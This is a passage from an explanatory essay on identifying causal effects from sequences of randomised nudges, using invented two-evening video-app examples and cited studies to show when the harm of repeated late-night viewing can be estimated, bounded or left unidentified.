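Before Sojitra and Syrgkanis, researchers who wanted to identify more from a sequence of instruments had to make stronger assumptions. Miquel (2002), in *Identification of Dynamic Treatment Effects by Instrumental Variables*, studied people who could take part in a programme more than once, and noted that the result of the first period can influence participation in the second. As Sojitra and Syrgkanis explain, Miquel's assumptions identify the effect of watching on both evenings as well as the effects of watching on one. However, they require that the second nudge not depend on first-evening uptake or on anything that happened in between, which rules out an adaptive platform. A platform that tossed a coin on each evening would meet that condition, but Miquel also assumes that second-evening uptake depends only on the second nudge. A user who ignores Tuesday's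 notification because Monday's video bored her violates this assumption, however well the platform randomises.

Han (2018), in *Identification in Nonparametric Models for Dynamic Treatment Effects*, seeks to identify the average outcome for everyone under a given sequence of actions, including people whom no nudge would move. He allows always-takers and even defiers, and lets uptake depend on past outcomes and past uptake. But in addition to the nudge, which affects the outcome only through uptake, he needs a second variable that affects the outcome but not uptake. His example is air quality, which affects patients with respiratory disease but which they cannot fully predict when they decide whether to take a treatment.

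For the video app, the second variable might be overnight street noise, which a user cannot foresee at eleven o'clock. It would have to be independent of users' hidden traits, at least after adjusting for what the app has recorded. It would also have to vary enough to offset the effect of watching, so that a quiet night with the video is as good as some noisier night without it. Han also assumes *sequential rank similarity*, which means roughly that the hidden factors behind a person's outcomes have the same distribution whether or not she takes the action in a given period. If the second variable is missing or varies too little, his method gives bounds instead of a single figure. Few platforms are likely to have recorded such a variable.

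Michael, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Marginal Structural Mean Models for Time-Varying Treatment*, also recover effects for the whole population, and applied their method to the effect of the delivery hospital on the survival of newborns. They need no second variable. Their key assumption is that no hidden trait affects how strongly the nudge changes uptake. Written for one period, with U for the hidden traits and H for the recorded history, it is

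E[D(1) − D(0) | U, H] = E[D(1) − D(0) | H]

Loneliness may lead people to watch more and feel worse, but it may not make them more responsive to notifications. The estimator then gives each observation a positive or negative weight based on how likely its nudge was and how strongly nudges change uptake for people with the same history.

This assumption fits badly with one-sided noncompliance. If nobody can watch without a nudge, D(0) is always zero, and the change in uptake equals uptake among nudged users. The assumption then implies that, among nudged users with the same recorded history, hidden traits do not affect who watches. Viewers and non-viewers would differ only by chance, and an analyst could compare them directly without an instrument. So the approach of Michael and colleagues is most useful when people can take the action without a nudge, which is the situation that Theorem 1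 excludes.

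## Why the harm of repeated use is harder to identify

Critics of engagement products rarely worry about one video. They usually claim that watching night after night makes people worse off. In the two-evening experiment, the closest quantity to that claim is the *always-treat effect*, which is the effect of watching on both evenings among users who watch on both when nudged on both:

τ₁₁ = E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | D(1,1) = (1,1)]

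Sojitra and Syrgkanis prove that the assumptions behind Theorem 1 are not enough to identify this effect. It remains unidentified even with one-sided noncompliance or an unlimited number of users.

### Two populations with the same data

The proof is a small invented example. Every user watches if nudged on Monday alone or on Tuesday alone. If the app nudges them on both evenings, everybody watches on Monday, but half of them, the *stoppers*, ignore Tuesday's nudge. The other half are the *repeaters*. The app flips a fair coin each evening to decide whether to nudge each user, so a quarter of each type gets each of the four nudge sequences. The outcome is a score that can be negative.

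| | Population A: stoppers | Population A: repeaters | Population B: stoppers | Population B: repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after no videos | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Score after any viewing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of viewing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The always-treat effect is the effect on repeaters, which is 4 in population A and 0 in population B. But an analyst would see the same data from either population. In both, users who got no nudges split evenly between scores of 2 and −2, and everyone else scores 2. Among users nudged twice, half watch twice and half watch once. The two when-to-treat effects and the mixture effect are also all 2 in each population.

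The populations differ only in which users would have scored −2 without the videos. The analyst can see those scores only among users who got no nudges, and those users never had the chance to stop or repeat.

Even the sign of the effect can be unknown. Sojitra and Syrgkanis describe their two effects as having opposite signs, although the effects are 4 and 0. If the scores after no videos are 4 and −2 instead of 2 and −2, the effect on repeaters is 4 in one population and −2 in the other, and the data are still identical.

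With a single nudge, the analyst could subtract the never-takers' contribution from the control group's average, because never-takers in the nudged group had watched nothing. Stoppers have watched Monday's video, so their ratings don't show how they would feel after watching nothing. Nguyen, Stuart and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation*, describe the general problem as "two unknowns in one equation", because the analyst knows the untreated average of the whole group but not of its two parts. They warn against assuming that a treatment has no effect on noncompliers who received some of its active ingredient, and this applies to stoppers because they have had half the treatment.

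### The condition that rescues the effect

Sojitra and Syrgkanis add a condition about Monday's viewers:

Cov(Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), D₂(1,1) | Z₁ = 1, D₁ = 1, S₀) = 0

Among users with the same starting record who watched on Monday after a nudge, Monday's video alone must have the same average effect on those who would watch again if nudged on Tuesday (repeaters) as on those who would not (stoppers). This condition allows repeaters to be lonelier than stoppers to begin with, and it allows Tuesday's video to have any effect.

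Let g be the share of first-evening compliers who would comply again. Let t be their average effect from Monday's video alone, which is the when-to-treat effect τ₁₀, and let q be the same effect among stoppers. Finally, let b be the average effect on first-evening compliers of what they watch when nudged on both evenings. Some of them watch twice and the others watch once, so

b = g × τ₁₁ + (1 − g) × q

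The experiment identifies b, g and t, but not q. The condition makes q equal to t, which gives the formula in Theorem 3:

τ₁₁(S₀) = [b(S₀) − (1 − g(S₀)) × t(S₀)] / g(S₀)

The analyst applies the theorem separately to each starting record and then averages the results, weighting each by the share of all users who have that record and would watch on both evenings. The theorem also requires Monday's nudge to be independent of the ratings users would give after any fixed pattern of viewing. Assigning the nudge by coin flip guarantees this.

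In the two-evening example, 20% of users watch on Monday when nudged, and 12% watch on both evenings when nudged on both. So g is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, and t is −0.20.

To find b, the analyst compares how Monday's viewers average when the app sends everyone both nudges, which is 6.10, with what they would have averaged without any videos. Estimating the second average requires data on users who ignored Monday's nudge and got none on Tuesday, so they watched nothing. Suppose they average 7.145. People like them are 80% of all users, so they contribute 0.80 × 7.145 = 5.716 to the average of 7.00 among users who got no nudges. The other 20%, who would have watched on Monday if nudged, contribute the remaining 1.284, so their average is 1.284 / 0.20 = 6.42. Nudging them on both evenings lowers their average from 6.42 to 6.10, so b is −0.32.

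If we ignore differences in starting records, Theorem 3 gives

(−0.32 − 0.4 × −0.20) / 0.6 = −0.40

Sojitra and Syrgkanis also give a cruder method, which assumes that people who watch on only one evening when nudged on both have the same average effect as people who comply with a single nudge on that evening. This method gives the −0.53 mentioned in the previous section. Theorem 3 needs an assumption only about Monday's viewers, because it uses the ratings of people who ignored Monday's nudge to separate out those who watched on Tuesday alone.

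### Staggered compliance

Under *staggered compliance*, anyone who complies with the first nudge also complies with every later one, though users who ignored Monday's nudge may still respond to Tuesday's. There are no stoppers, so g is 1 and the always-treat effect is b.

A trial can come close to this if people decide once whether to enrol and then follow every instruction. Under staggered compliance, people stop the treatment when the nudges stop. This is less strict than *staggered adoption*, in which people who start a treatment can never stop.

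Sojitra and Syrgkanis show that the always-treat effect then equals the effect of a nudging policy on first-evening compliers. The policy nudges everyone on Monday, and on Tuesday it nudges only those who watched on Monday. In the example, it would lower the average rating from 7.00 to 6.936. Dividing this change of −0.064 by the 20% who watched on Monday gives −0.32.

In the example, the return rate is 60%, so staggered compliance is false and −0.32 is not the always-treat effect. The figure is still useful because it measures the harm to Monday's viewers from an app that nudges users again if they responded, which is roughly what many platforms do. Identifying this harm requires no assumption about stoppers. A regulator who wants to restrict this kind of repeat nudging may not need the always-treat effect.

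An auditor can refute staggered compliance by finding one user who watched after Monday's nudge and ignored Tuesday's, but she cannot test the correlation condition this way because she never sees the effect of Monday's video on any individual.

For longer sequences, Sojitra and Syrgkanis prove identification of the always-treat effect only under staggered compliance. This is a strong assumption over fourteen nights. Even if 90% of each night's viewers returned the next night, only about a quarter of the first night's viewers would watch on all fourteen.

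Their simulations of the always-treat estimator also assume staggered compliance. With two periods, 5,000 people and 10 recorded variables, the typical error is 0.138, and 93% of the confidence intervals contain the true effect. With three periods, 2,000 people and 100 variables, the typical error is 1.357, which is too large to be useful. Every simulated person who complies in the first period complies again, and the actions affect everyone equally, so the simulations do not test how the method performs when harm influences who returns.

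### Which way the formula errs

Substituting the true value of b into the formula gives its error, meaning the formula's answer minus the true always-treat effect:

[g × τ₁₁ + (1 − g) × q − (1 − g) × t] / g − τ₁₁ = ((1 − g) / g) × (q − t)

Suppose Monday's video harms stoppers most. They lose 0.35 from it, so q is −0.35. Since the average over all first-evening compliers is −0.20, repeaters must lose only 0.10 from the same video. Suppose also that the true always-treat effect is −0.30. These figures fit the data, because 0.6 × −0.30 + 0.4 × −0.35 = −0.32. The formula still gives −0.40, an error of (0.4 / 0.6) × (−0.35 + 0.20) = −0.10. It overstates the harm to people who keep watching because it uses a loss of only 0.20 for stoppers and attributes the rest of their loss to repeaters.

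Now suppose the users who keep watching are harmed more. Stoppers lose 0.05 from Monday's video and repeaters lose 0.30. With the same b of −0.32, the true always-treat effect is −0.50. The formula again returns −0.40, which now understates the harm by 0.10.

The error depends on the return rate and on the gap between q, the average effect on stoppers, and t, the average effect on all first-evening compliers. With a gap of 0.15, the error is less than 0.02 if 90% of first-evening compliers return, and 0.60 if only 20% do. The formula is therefore least reliable for notifications that people soon learn to ignore.

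The first case also shows how the mixture effect can mislead. Sojitra and Syrgkanis suggest that if the mixture effect is much larger than the when-to-treat effects, the difference may come from the people who were treated twice, but only if the single-evening effects do not differ much between groups of compliers. In this case, people who watch on both evenings lose the least, at 0.30, compared with 0.35 for those who watch only on Monday and 0.36 for those who watch only on Tuesday. Yet the mixture effect is −0.33 and both when-to-treat effects are −0.20, which makes repeated viewing appear to cause the extra harm.

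### Do harmed users stop or keep watching?

Harm from one use could make a user either less or more likely to follow the next nudge. One user might sleep badly after a late video and ignore the next notification. Another might feel low the next day and open the app because of her mood.

Some people keep watching things that make them feel bad. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), an interview study, one participant described "reveling in self-hatred" and another said that the dopamine from short videos "can keep you stuck". Participants also felt that platforms gave too much weight to signals such as watch time, which users can hardly avoid giving. If an app treats Monday's unhappy viewing as interest, it may recommend more of the same on Tuesday. Interviews can show that this happens to some people, but not how common it is.

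*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, reports similar evidence from a field experiment. A browser extension hid toxic content at random for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Hiding it reduced the time people spent on these platforms, so unpleasant material can keep people on a platform. A further survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious. But we can't tell from the average fall in time spent whether the people most upset by the content were the ones it kept there.

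The closest thing to a causal test of the feedback from harm to use is *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024). In it, 102 people read two web pages drawn at random from either a negative set or a neutral set, and those who read negative pages reported worse mood. When everyone then browsed freely, the negative group chose more negative pages, with an average negativity score of 0.034 compared with 0.026. This supports the idea that harmed users seek out more of what harmed them. However, everyone was asked to browse for ten minutes, so nobody could choose to stop, which is the option that matters most here. People assigned negative pages may also have kept reading about the same grim subject for reasons unrelated to mood.

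Studies of everyday use mostly find little connection between mood and use. *Adolescents' Self-Regulation of Social Media Use* (Dreier, Low and colleagues, 2024) logged the phone use of 19 adolescents for about a month. Thirteen did not adjust their use to their mood, and the other six adjusted it in different ways. *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect* found that feeling worse than usual did not predict later social media use among 91 adolescents. The odds of use were 1.13 times as high for each extra point of negative feeling, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.52, so a fair-sized effect in either direction is still possible. Among adults, *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* found no association between people's mood and their use of social apps in the same week. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use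 and Negative Emotions* (Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed longer studies, in which mental health predicted later use only in girls, only slightly, or not at all.

These null results do not support the correlation condition, because they are about mood and the condition is about the *effect of a video* on wellbeing. A teenager may be miserable on Tuesday because of an exam, and her return to the app that evening does not show how Monday's video affected her. The condition can also fail when harm has no influence on the decision to return. If people with poor self-control both lose more sleep from a late-night video and find the next notification harder to resist, repeaters will be harmed more even if none of them notices the harm.

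An auditor can use her own experiment to estimate t and g separately for different kinds of user. Suppose half of the first-evening compliers sleep badly, lose 0.30 from Monday's video and return 40% of the time. The other half sleep well, lose 0.10 and return 80% of the time. The overall figures are still −0.20 and 0.6, but the more harmed group stops more often, so three quarters of stoppers are bad sleepers. If the condition holds within each group, stoppers lose 0.25 on average and the always-treat effect is −0.37 instead of −0.40. Estimating by group removes the error from recorded differences in sleep. However, such a strong correlation between harm and stopping across a recorded trait makes a similar correlation across unrecorded ones more likely.

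The evidence gives an auditor no good reason to assume that the correlation is zero for an engagement product, and it does not show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

### Other assumptions, and bounds

Another option is to assume that stoppers and repeaters would have felt the same without any videos. Nguyen and colleagues study this kind of assumption, called *principal ignorability*, under one-sided noncompliance. It requires that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average untreated outcome whether or not they would comply. In one of their examples, unemployed workers were either offered a week of job-search training or given a booklet, and just over half of those offered the training attended. The trial's researchers had asked workers beforehand how motivated they were to take part in such a programme, which makes the assumption more believable there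 than in most studies.

Few apps ask their users how likely they are to keep watching. Suppose that, among users nudged twice, repeaters average 5.90 and stoppers 6.40, and that all first-evening compliers together would have averaged 6.42 without any videos. Applying 6.42 to both groups gives an always-treat effect of 5.90 − 6.42 = −0.52. But the true effect is −0.30, so repeaters would have averaged only 6.20 without the videos. The estimate overstates the harm by 0.22 because repeaters would have been less happy than the average first-evening complier even without the videos.

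Nguyen and colleagues recommend varying such an untestable assumption over a plausible range and reporting how the estimate changes. The same can be done with q. Solving the equation for b gives

τ₁₁ = (b − (1 − g) × q) / g

so in the example every extra 0.10 of harm to stoppers reduces the estimated harm to repeaters by about 0.07. If an auditor can defend limits on q, she gets limits on the always-treat effect. *Bounds on causal effects in 2ᴷ factorial experiments with non-compliance* (2024) takes a similar approach to experiments that randomise several treatments together, and derives ranges for effects on compliers under weaker assumptions than an exact answer would need.

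Suppose that watching on one evening changes a user's rating by between −1 and 0, whoever she is. The average over first-evening compliers is −0.20, and stoppers are 40% of them. If repeaters lose nothing from Monday's video, stoppers must account for the entire loss, and q is −0.20 / 0.4 = −0.50. At the other extreme, stoppers lose nothing and q is 0. The always-treat effect therefore lies between

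(−0.32 − 0.4 × 0) / 0.6 = −0.53 and (−0.32 + 0.4 × 0.50) / 0.6 = −0.20

This range includes the true effect of −0.30 and excludes zero. With a real sample, each end would have sampling error. An auditor could narrow the range to between −0.40 and −0.20 by showing that harmed users tend to stop watching, or to between −0.53 and −0.40 by showing that they tend to continue.

Any lower limit of −0.50 or below would give the same range as −1, because the range depends on the assumption that one evening's viewing never improves anyone's wellbeing. If we let the effect go as high as +0.20, q can be anywhere from −0.80 to +0.20, and the always-treat effect anywhere from −0.67 to 0. We could then no longer rule out that watching on both evenings is harmless. With no limits except the ends of the rating scale, these averages are consistent with an always-treat effect anywhere from −4.10 to +1.87.

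The claim that nobody benefits is probably false if taken literally. Dreier and colleagues note that earlier research found positive, negative and null relationships between social media use and mental health, depending on the adolescent. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day diary study of adolescents, found negative effects to be more common than similar studies had. One possible reason is that it asked about the whole day each evening, and some harm may appear only after a delay. Both findings concern social media use in general, not the effect of one late video. For the bounds, it is enough that Monday's video does not improve wellbeing *on average* among either stoppers or repeaters, which can be true even if some people in both groups benefit.

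Randomised single nudges would provide the best evidence against a positive average effect among stoppers or repeaters. An auditor could use them to estimate the effect of one evening's viewing in many kinds of user, especially in groups where nearly everyone returns and in groups where hardly anyone does. If the effect is zero or negative in every group, a positive average among stoppers or repeaters would be less plausible, though unrecorded differences between users could still produce one.

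Past diary data are a better guide to a viewing limit for a group than for any one person. *Changing or stable?* compared the effects on individual adolescents' wellbeing across two studies and found a correlation of only 0.11, so a user who seemed unharmed last year may be harmed now. The overall spread of effects was fairly similar in the two studies. Even a group limit would need data on similar viewing, because a diary of afternoon scrolling is weak evidence about a video that starts at eleven at night.

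## Why one-sided noncompliance often fails for recommendations

The results of the last two sections depend on one-sided noncompliance, the assumption that nobody can take the action on an evening without a nudge that evening. Sojitra and Syrgkanis defend it for settings where someone tightly controls access, and they name digital recommendations as an application of their method. But most recommendations do not control access. Unlike the clothing brand's discount, a recommended video is available to users who got no notification, and they can find it through search, a friend's link, a channel subscription, autoplay or another app.

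### Which nudges control access

The table classifies some common nudges by whether a user can take the action without them.

| Nudge | Uptake | Ways to do it without the nudge | Does the nudge control access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use discount code tied to an account | Redeeming the code | None | Yes |
| Discount code that anyone can type in | Redeeming the code | A friend or a coupon site passes it on | No |
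| Invitation to a feature that only invited users have | Using the feature | None, though a rival app may offer something similar | Yes, for that feature |
| Notification recommending a public video | Starting the video | Search, links, subscriptions, autoplay, other apps | No |
| Place on a streaming homepage | Starting the title | Search, or the list of titles already begun | No |
| Reminder to open an app | Opening the app | Tapping its icon | No |
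| Reminder to stop for the night | Closing the app | Closing it unprompted | No |

Small details of the product can change whether noncompliance is one-sided. A code that stays valid for a week satisfies the condition if there is only one offer, but not if there is a new offer every night, because a customer who got Monday's code can redeem it on Tuesday even if they get no offer that night.

Whether noncompliance is one-sided also depends on how uptake is defined. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe a field experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their screen time. Only the treatment group could use the app to set daily limits, and 89% of that group did. Noncompliance was therefore one-sided if uptake means using the tool, but not if it means limiting one's phone use, since people in the control group could do that with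 another app or by leaving the phone in the kitchen.

According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), Netflix users can play a title from the homepage recommendations, continue something they have already started, or search. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours, but some of that viewing would happen without them, because people also click on recommendations for things they already meant to watch.

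Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate how much recommendations change what Netflix users watch. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. If titles were recommended to average users and there were no defiers, a third of those who watched after a recommendation would be always-takers. But Netflix targets users who are likely to want a title, and they are also more likely to watch it without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues compare a targeted user who gets the recommendation with an average user who does not, and divide the difference in their chances of watching into three parts. Prior inclination accounts for 51% of it, the stronger response of targeted users for 42%, and the effect a recommendation would have on anyone for 7%. Combined with the tripling, these shares imply that roughly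 half of the targeted viewers would have watched the title anyway. The estimates come from a statistical model of choice, although the model's predictions of how users switch between titles agreed well with a randomised experiment.

In an older study of Amazon, *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. From over 4,000 such cases, they concluded that an even larger share of clicks on recommendations, at least 75%, would probably have happened anyway. For example, someone who is looking at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may well have been about to search for a hat.

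### Why monotonicity is not enough for a sequence

With one nudge, always-takers are only a nuisance. The LATE is still identified if there are no defiers, as Imbens and Angrist proved. One might hope that the same assumption, applied evening by evening, would rescue the two-evening experiment:

D₁(1) ≥ D₁(0) and D₂(Z₁, 1) ≥ D₂(Z₁, 0)

Sojitra and Syrgkanis show that it does not, using another pair of invented populations. If the app sends no nudges, half of each population, the *finders*, discover the video on Tuesday, and the other half, the *non-finders*, watch nothing. Anyone who gets at least one nudge watches only on the evenings they are nudged, and always on those evenings. A finder who watches on Monday after a nudge therefore doesn't look for the video on Tuesday. This behavior satisfies monotonicity because a nudge never stops anyone from watching that evening.

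The app assigns a quarter of each type to each of the four nudge sequences. The outcome is again a score that can be negative.

| | Population A: non-finders | Population A: finders | Population B: non-finders | Population B: finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches if the app sends nothing | Neither evening | Tuesday | Neither evening | Tuesday |
| Score after watching on Monday only | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
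| Score after anything else | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of watching on Monday only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The when-to-treat effect for Monday concerns users whom Monday's nudge moves from watching nothing to watching on Monday only. These are the non-finders, so the effect is 4 in population A and 0 in population B. (The text beside the table in the paper lists outcomes that belong to the authors' other counterexample. The figures here are the table's.)

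The data are the same in both populations. Everyone nudged only on Monday watches that day, and half of them score 2 and half score −2. All other users score −2, and half of those who got no nudges watch on Tuesday. To tell the populations apart, an analyst would have to know whether the high scores belong to finders or non-finders. But finders can be identified only when the app sends no nudges, and the high scores occur only when it sends one on Monday. Theorem 1's ratio is 2 for both populations, but the when-to-treat effect is not 2 in either. If the low score after Monday's video were −4 instead, the effect would be 4 in one population and −2 in the other, so even its sign can be unknown.

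### Habit breaks the assumption

Finders come across the video without help from the platform. Habit creates a harder problem because the nudge itself causes the later viewing. Suppose a user follows Monday's notification and then opens the app on her own on Tuesday, which she would not have done otherwise. For her, D(0,0) = (0,0) but D(1,0) = (1,1). One-sided noncompliance rules out such users because it requires D₂(1,0) = 0 for everyone. Applying Theorem 1 to an engagement product therefore assumes that Monday's viewing never leads to viewing on Tuesday without another nudge.

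Critics of these products allege the opposite. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations as addictive features, and warns of compulsive behaviour. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In the United States, Allcott and colleagues report, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

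Economists call a product habit-forming if using it now increases later use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for this by paying a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their social media use. During the three weeks of payments, the group used social media for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group. Six weeks after the payments ended, the difference was still 12 minutes a day, about a fifth of the original effect. They also found evidence that people are inattentive to habit formation, which suggests that people do little to guard against it.

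The experiment took place in 2020, did not cover TikTok, and reduced use instead of increasing it with notifications, so an auditor cannot use it to estimate how many people a late-night notification brings back the next day. But it is good evidence that use in one period affects use in the next, which is enough to make the assumption doubtful. A habit is not necessarily harmful. Allcott and colleagues point out that it can also come from learning to use something that benefits the user.

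A user may also return because Monday's viewing changed what the platform shows her. In November 2026, the Commission issued further preliminary findings that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok told the Associated Press that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). If the Commission is right, a user who follows one notification will find similar videos in her feed the next day and can watch them without another notification.

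An analyst could instead count every recommendation in the feed as a nudge. Sequential ignorability allows the platform to base Tuesday's nudges on Monday's viewing, so the feed's reaction would no longer violate the assumptions. But the feed would have to choose its recommendations partly at random and record the probabilities. An hour of short videos may also include hundreds of recommendations, and fourteen notifications already produced too many possible sequences to manage.

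### When one viewing leads to another

Suppose the app nudges users on Monday only, and 20% of them watch that evening. Half of these viewers watch again on Tuesday without a nudge. Nobody watches on either evening unless the app nudged them on Monday. Watching once lowers any user's Wednesday rating by 0.10, and watching on both evenings lowers it by 0.30.

A tenth of users therefore lose 0.10 and another tenth lose 0.30, so the average rating falls by 0.04. Dividing this change by the 20% of users who responded gives −0.20. An analyst who relied on one-sided noncompliance would report −0.20 as the effect of watching on Monday only, but that effect is −0.10. The estimate also doesn't equal the effect of watching twice.

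An analyst who has a record of unprompted viewing can use it to test the assumption of one-sided noncompliance. Under that assumption, after a nudge on Monday only, the share of users who watch on Monday and not on Tuesday must equal the share who watch at all, so any difference shows that the assumption is false. Here the shares are 10% and 20%. Theorem 1's formula for the when-to-treat effect divides by the first share and gives −0.40, while the formula for the mixture effect divides by the second and gives −0.20. An analyst who recorded viewing only on evenings with a nudge would see no difference between the shares and might accept −0.20.

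### The effect of being drawn in once

The figure of −0.20 is still useful because it is the average effect of being drawn in on Monday, including whatever that leads to on Tuesday. Estimating this total effect does not require one-sided noncompliance, so there may be always-takers on Monday, and anyone may watch on Tuesday. If the app randomises Monday's nudge, the total effect is the LATE from the single-nudge experiment, with Monday's viewing as uptake and a later rating as the outcome.

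The method needs monotonicity on Monday and an exclusion restriction stricter than the one for sequences. Monday's nudge may affect later events, including Tuesday's viewing, only by changing whether the user watches on Monday. Someone who ignores the notification but remembers the title and looks it up the next day violates this restriction. So does someone who ignores Monday's notification and is then so tired of notifications that she ignores Tuesday's too, although the exclusion restriction for sequences allows this second case.

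The total effect also depends on what the platform does next. If the app sends no nudges on Tuesday, the estimate includes only unprompted returns. If it keeps nudging as usual, the estimate also includes the effect of any extra nudges that Monday's viewing triggered. Critics who say that an app draws people in probably mean the second version. The timing of the final rating also matters, since a rating on Wednesday cannot capture the full effect of a habit that lasts six weeks.

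An auditor can no longer tell which viewing did the harm. The same −0.20 would result if Monday's video lowered every viewer's outcome by 0.20 and returning had no further effect, or if one viewing were harmless and those who returned lost 0.40 each. A warning on the video might help in the first case, but in the second it would make more sense to change whatever brings people back.

### Counting only taps on the notification

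An analyst can make noncompliance one-sided by changing the definition of uptake. Let D be 1 if the user taps the notification and 0 if she doesn't, even if she watches the video anyway. A user can't tap a notification she didn't get, so D can never exceed Z. The platform also records taps reliably.

In the habit example, this definition correctly measures the average loss from tapping on Monday as 0.20, which includes the effect of the unprompted viewing that follows on Tuesday. But taps are a poor measure of repeated viewing. Suppose all of Monday's viewers tap again when they get a notification on Tuesday. They now all watch twice and lose 0.30, so the second tap appears to add only 0.10. The second viewing adds 0.20, but half of these users would have watched on Tuesday without the tap.

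The same dilution occurs with a single nudge. If watching a video causes 0.20 units of harm and three quarters of the people who tap the notification would have watched the video anyway, then tapping causes 0.05 units of harm on average. Sharma and colleagues found the same three-quarters share for clicks on Amazon. The 0.05 figure is accurate for the notification, but someone who took it for the effect of the video would understate the video's harm by a factor of four.

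The more serious problem is the exclusion restriction, which now requires the notification to affect wellbeing only through taps. This leaves out much of what notifications and recommendations do. A user may see the notification, swipe it away and search for the video an hour later. Suppose 10% of users tap, another 5% search for the video later, and each of them loses 0.20. The average falls by 0.03, and dividing by the 10% who tapped gives −0.30, because the formula attributes the losses of all 15% to that 10%.

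A notification can distract a user or wake her up even if she ignores it. A homepage recommendation has a less noticeable effect, because it takes a place that another title would have had. Zielnicki and colleagues measured this kind of substitution by randomly raising or lowering the share of recommendations from different categories. A user who ignores a recommended thriller might have watched the comedy it displaced, so the recommendation may have changed her evening even though she tapped nothing. If she does tap the thriller, the comparison is with what she would have done if the homepage had shown the comedy, and she might not have gone to bed in that case either.

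*Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) describes how nudging a user's friends can make the exclusion restriction more believable. If the app asks Anna's friends to send her a video, Anna never sees the request, so it cannot annoy her. *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) relies on a similar arrangement. Members of a network got notices of their contacts' work anniversaries, and the researchers used the timing of the notices to study the effect of receiving messages. They argued that a notice affected the person with the anniversary only through messages, because it invited her contacts to do nothing else. The argument is plausible for an anniversary. But an auditor who nudges friends learns about the effect of their messages, not the effect of the platform's own notifications, which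 she may have wanted to study.

### Reactance and the many meanings of watching

Once users can reach the recommended content by other routes, monotonicity becomes a separate assumption, and people's reactions to notifications can violate it. One such reaction is *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone tells you what to do. A user who was going to watch a video may decide not to because an app is pestering her about it.

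Counting taps does not solve this, because a user who reacts against the notification doesn't tap it. The analyst records her as a non-user, but she has changed her behaviour and her wellbeing may change too. Suppose 10% of users tap, watch the video and lose 0.20 in wellbeing. Another 5% would have watched without the notification, but it puts them off, and they gain 0.20 by going to bed. Average wellbeing falls by only 0.01, and dividing that by the 10% who tapped gives −0.10, half of their actual loss. The small intention-to-treat effect is correct in this case because the notification did protect some people, but it is not evidence that the video does little harm to those who watch it.

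"Watching" can also refer to different actions. Aridor and colleagues count a title when a user plays it, while Zielnicki and colleagues count it once she has watched for a set number of minutes. Autoplay can start a video the user did not choose, and she may leave it running while she does something else. One user with D = 1 may have seen half a minute and another three hours.

The method assumes that the nudge doesn't affect always-takers, but it can change when they watch. Someone who would have found the video at eight in the evening may wait for the notification and watch it at eleven. Suppose 15% of users are compliers who lose 0.20 each, and 5% are always-takers who lose 0.10 each by watching later. The average across all users falls by 0.035. Dividing by the 15% who are compliers gives −0.23 instead of −0.20, because the average includes the always-takers' lost sleep.

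Measuring uptake in minutes of viewing would capture some of these differences. The analyst would divide the change in ratings by the change in average minutes to get an effect per minute. But this estimate treats a minute at eight o'clock and a minute at midnight as the same dose, and averages over people whose viewing the nudge changed by very different amounts.

### Closing the other routes

A platform could restore one-sided noncompliance by withholding the video from everyone it does not nudge, in search and feeds as well as through links. It could also use a block to separate habit from the effect of the first viewing. In the habit example, suppose the app blocks the video on Tuesday for a random half of all users, including those it did not nudge on Monday. In the blocked half, the nudge causes an average harm of 0.02, or 0.10 per complier, which is the effect of watching once. In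 the other half, it causes a harm of 0.20 per complier, so unprompted returns account for an average of 0.10 per complier.

This design works best for something that is available in only one place. A user who cannot find a public video may watch it in another app or watch a similar one. Habits also tend to attach to an app rather than to a single video, so the platform might have to close the whole app for the night. This is plausible because the European Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen time breaks, including at night, and a platform could randomise who gets them. But a block can frustrate people, perhaps most of all those with a new habit. The harm measured in the blocked group would then come from both watching once and being refused a second time.

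Recording how each user reached an item is less intrusive. When Sharma and colleagues did their study, Amazon's web addresses contained a code showing whether a visitor had come from a search, a recommendation or some other page. With such records, an analyst can count the users who watched without a nudge. A single one disproves one-sided noncompliance, so it is much easier to check than the exclusion restriction. A later section describes a live feed in which researchers measured unprompted viewing directly.

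But the route a user took to an item doesn't establish what caused her to choose it. The log would show that the glove buyer reached the hat through a recommendation, but not that she was about to search for it. A user may also search for a video because of a notification she swiped away. The platform doesn't record viewing on a partner's phone or in a rival app, so a user who watches there appears not to have watched.

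### Living with the violations

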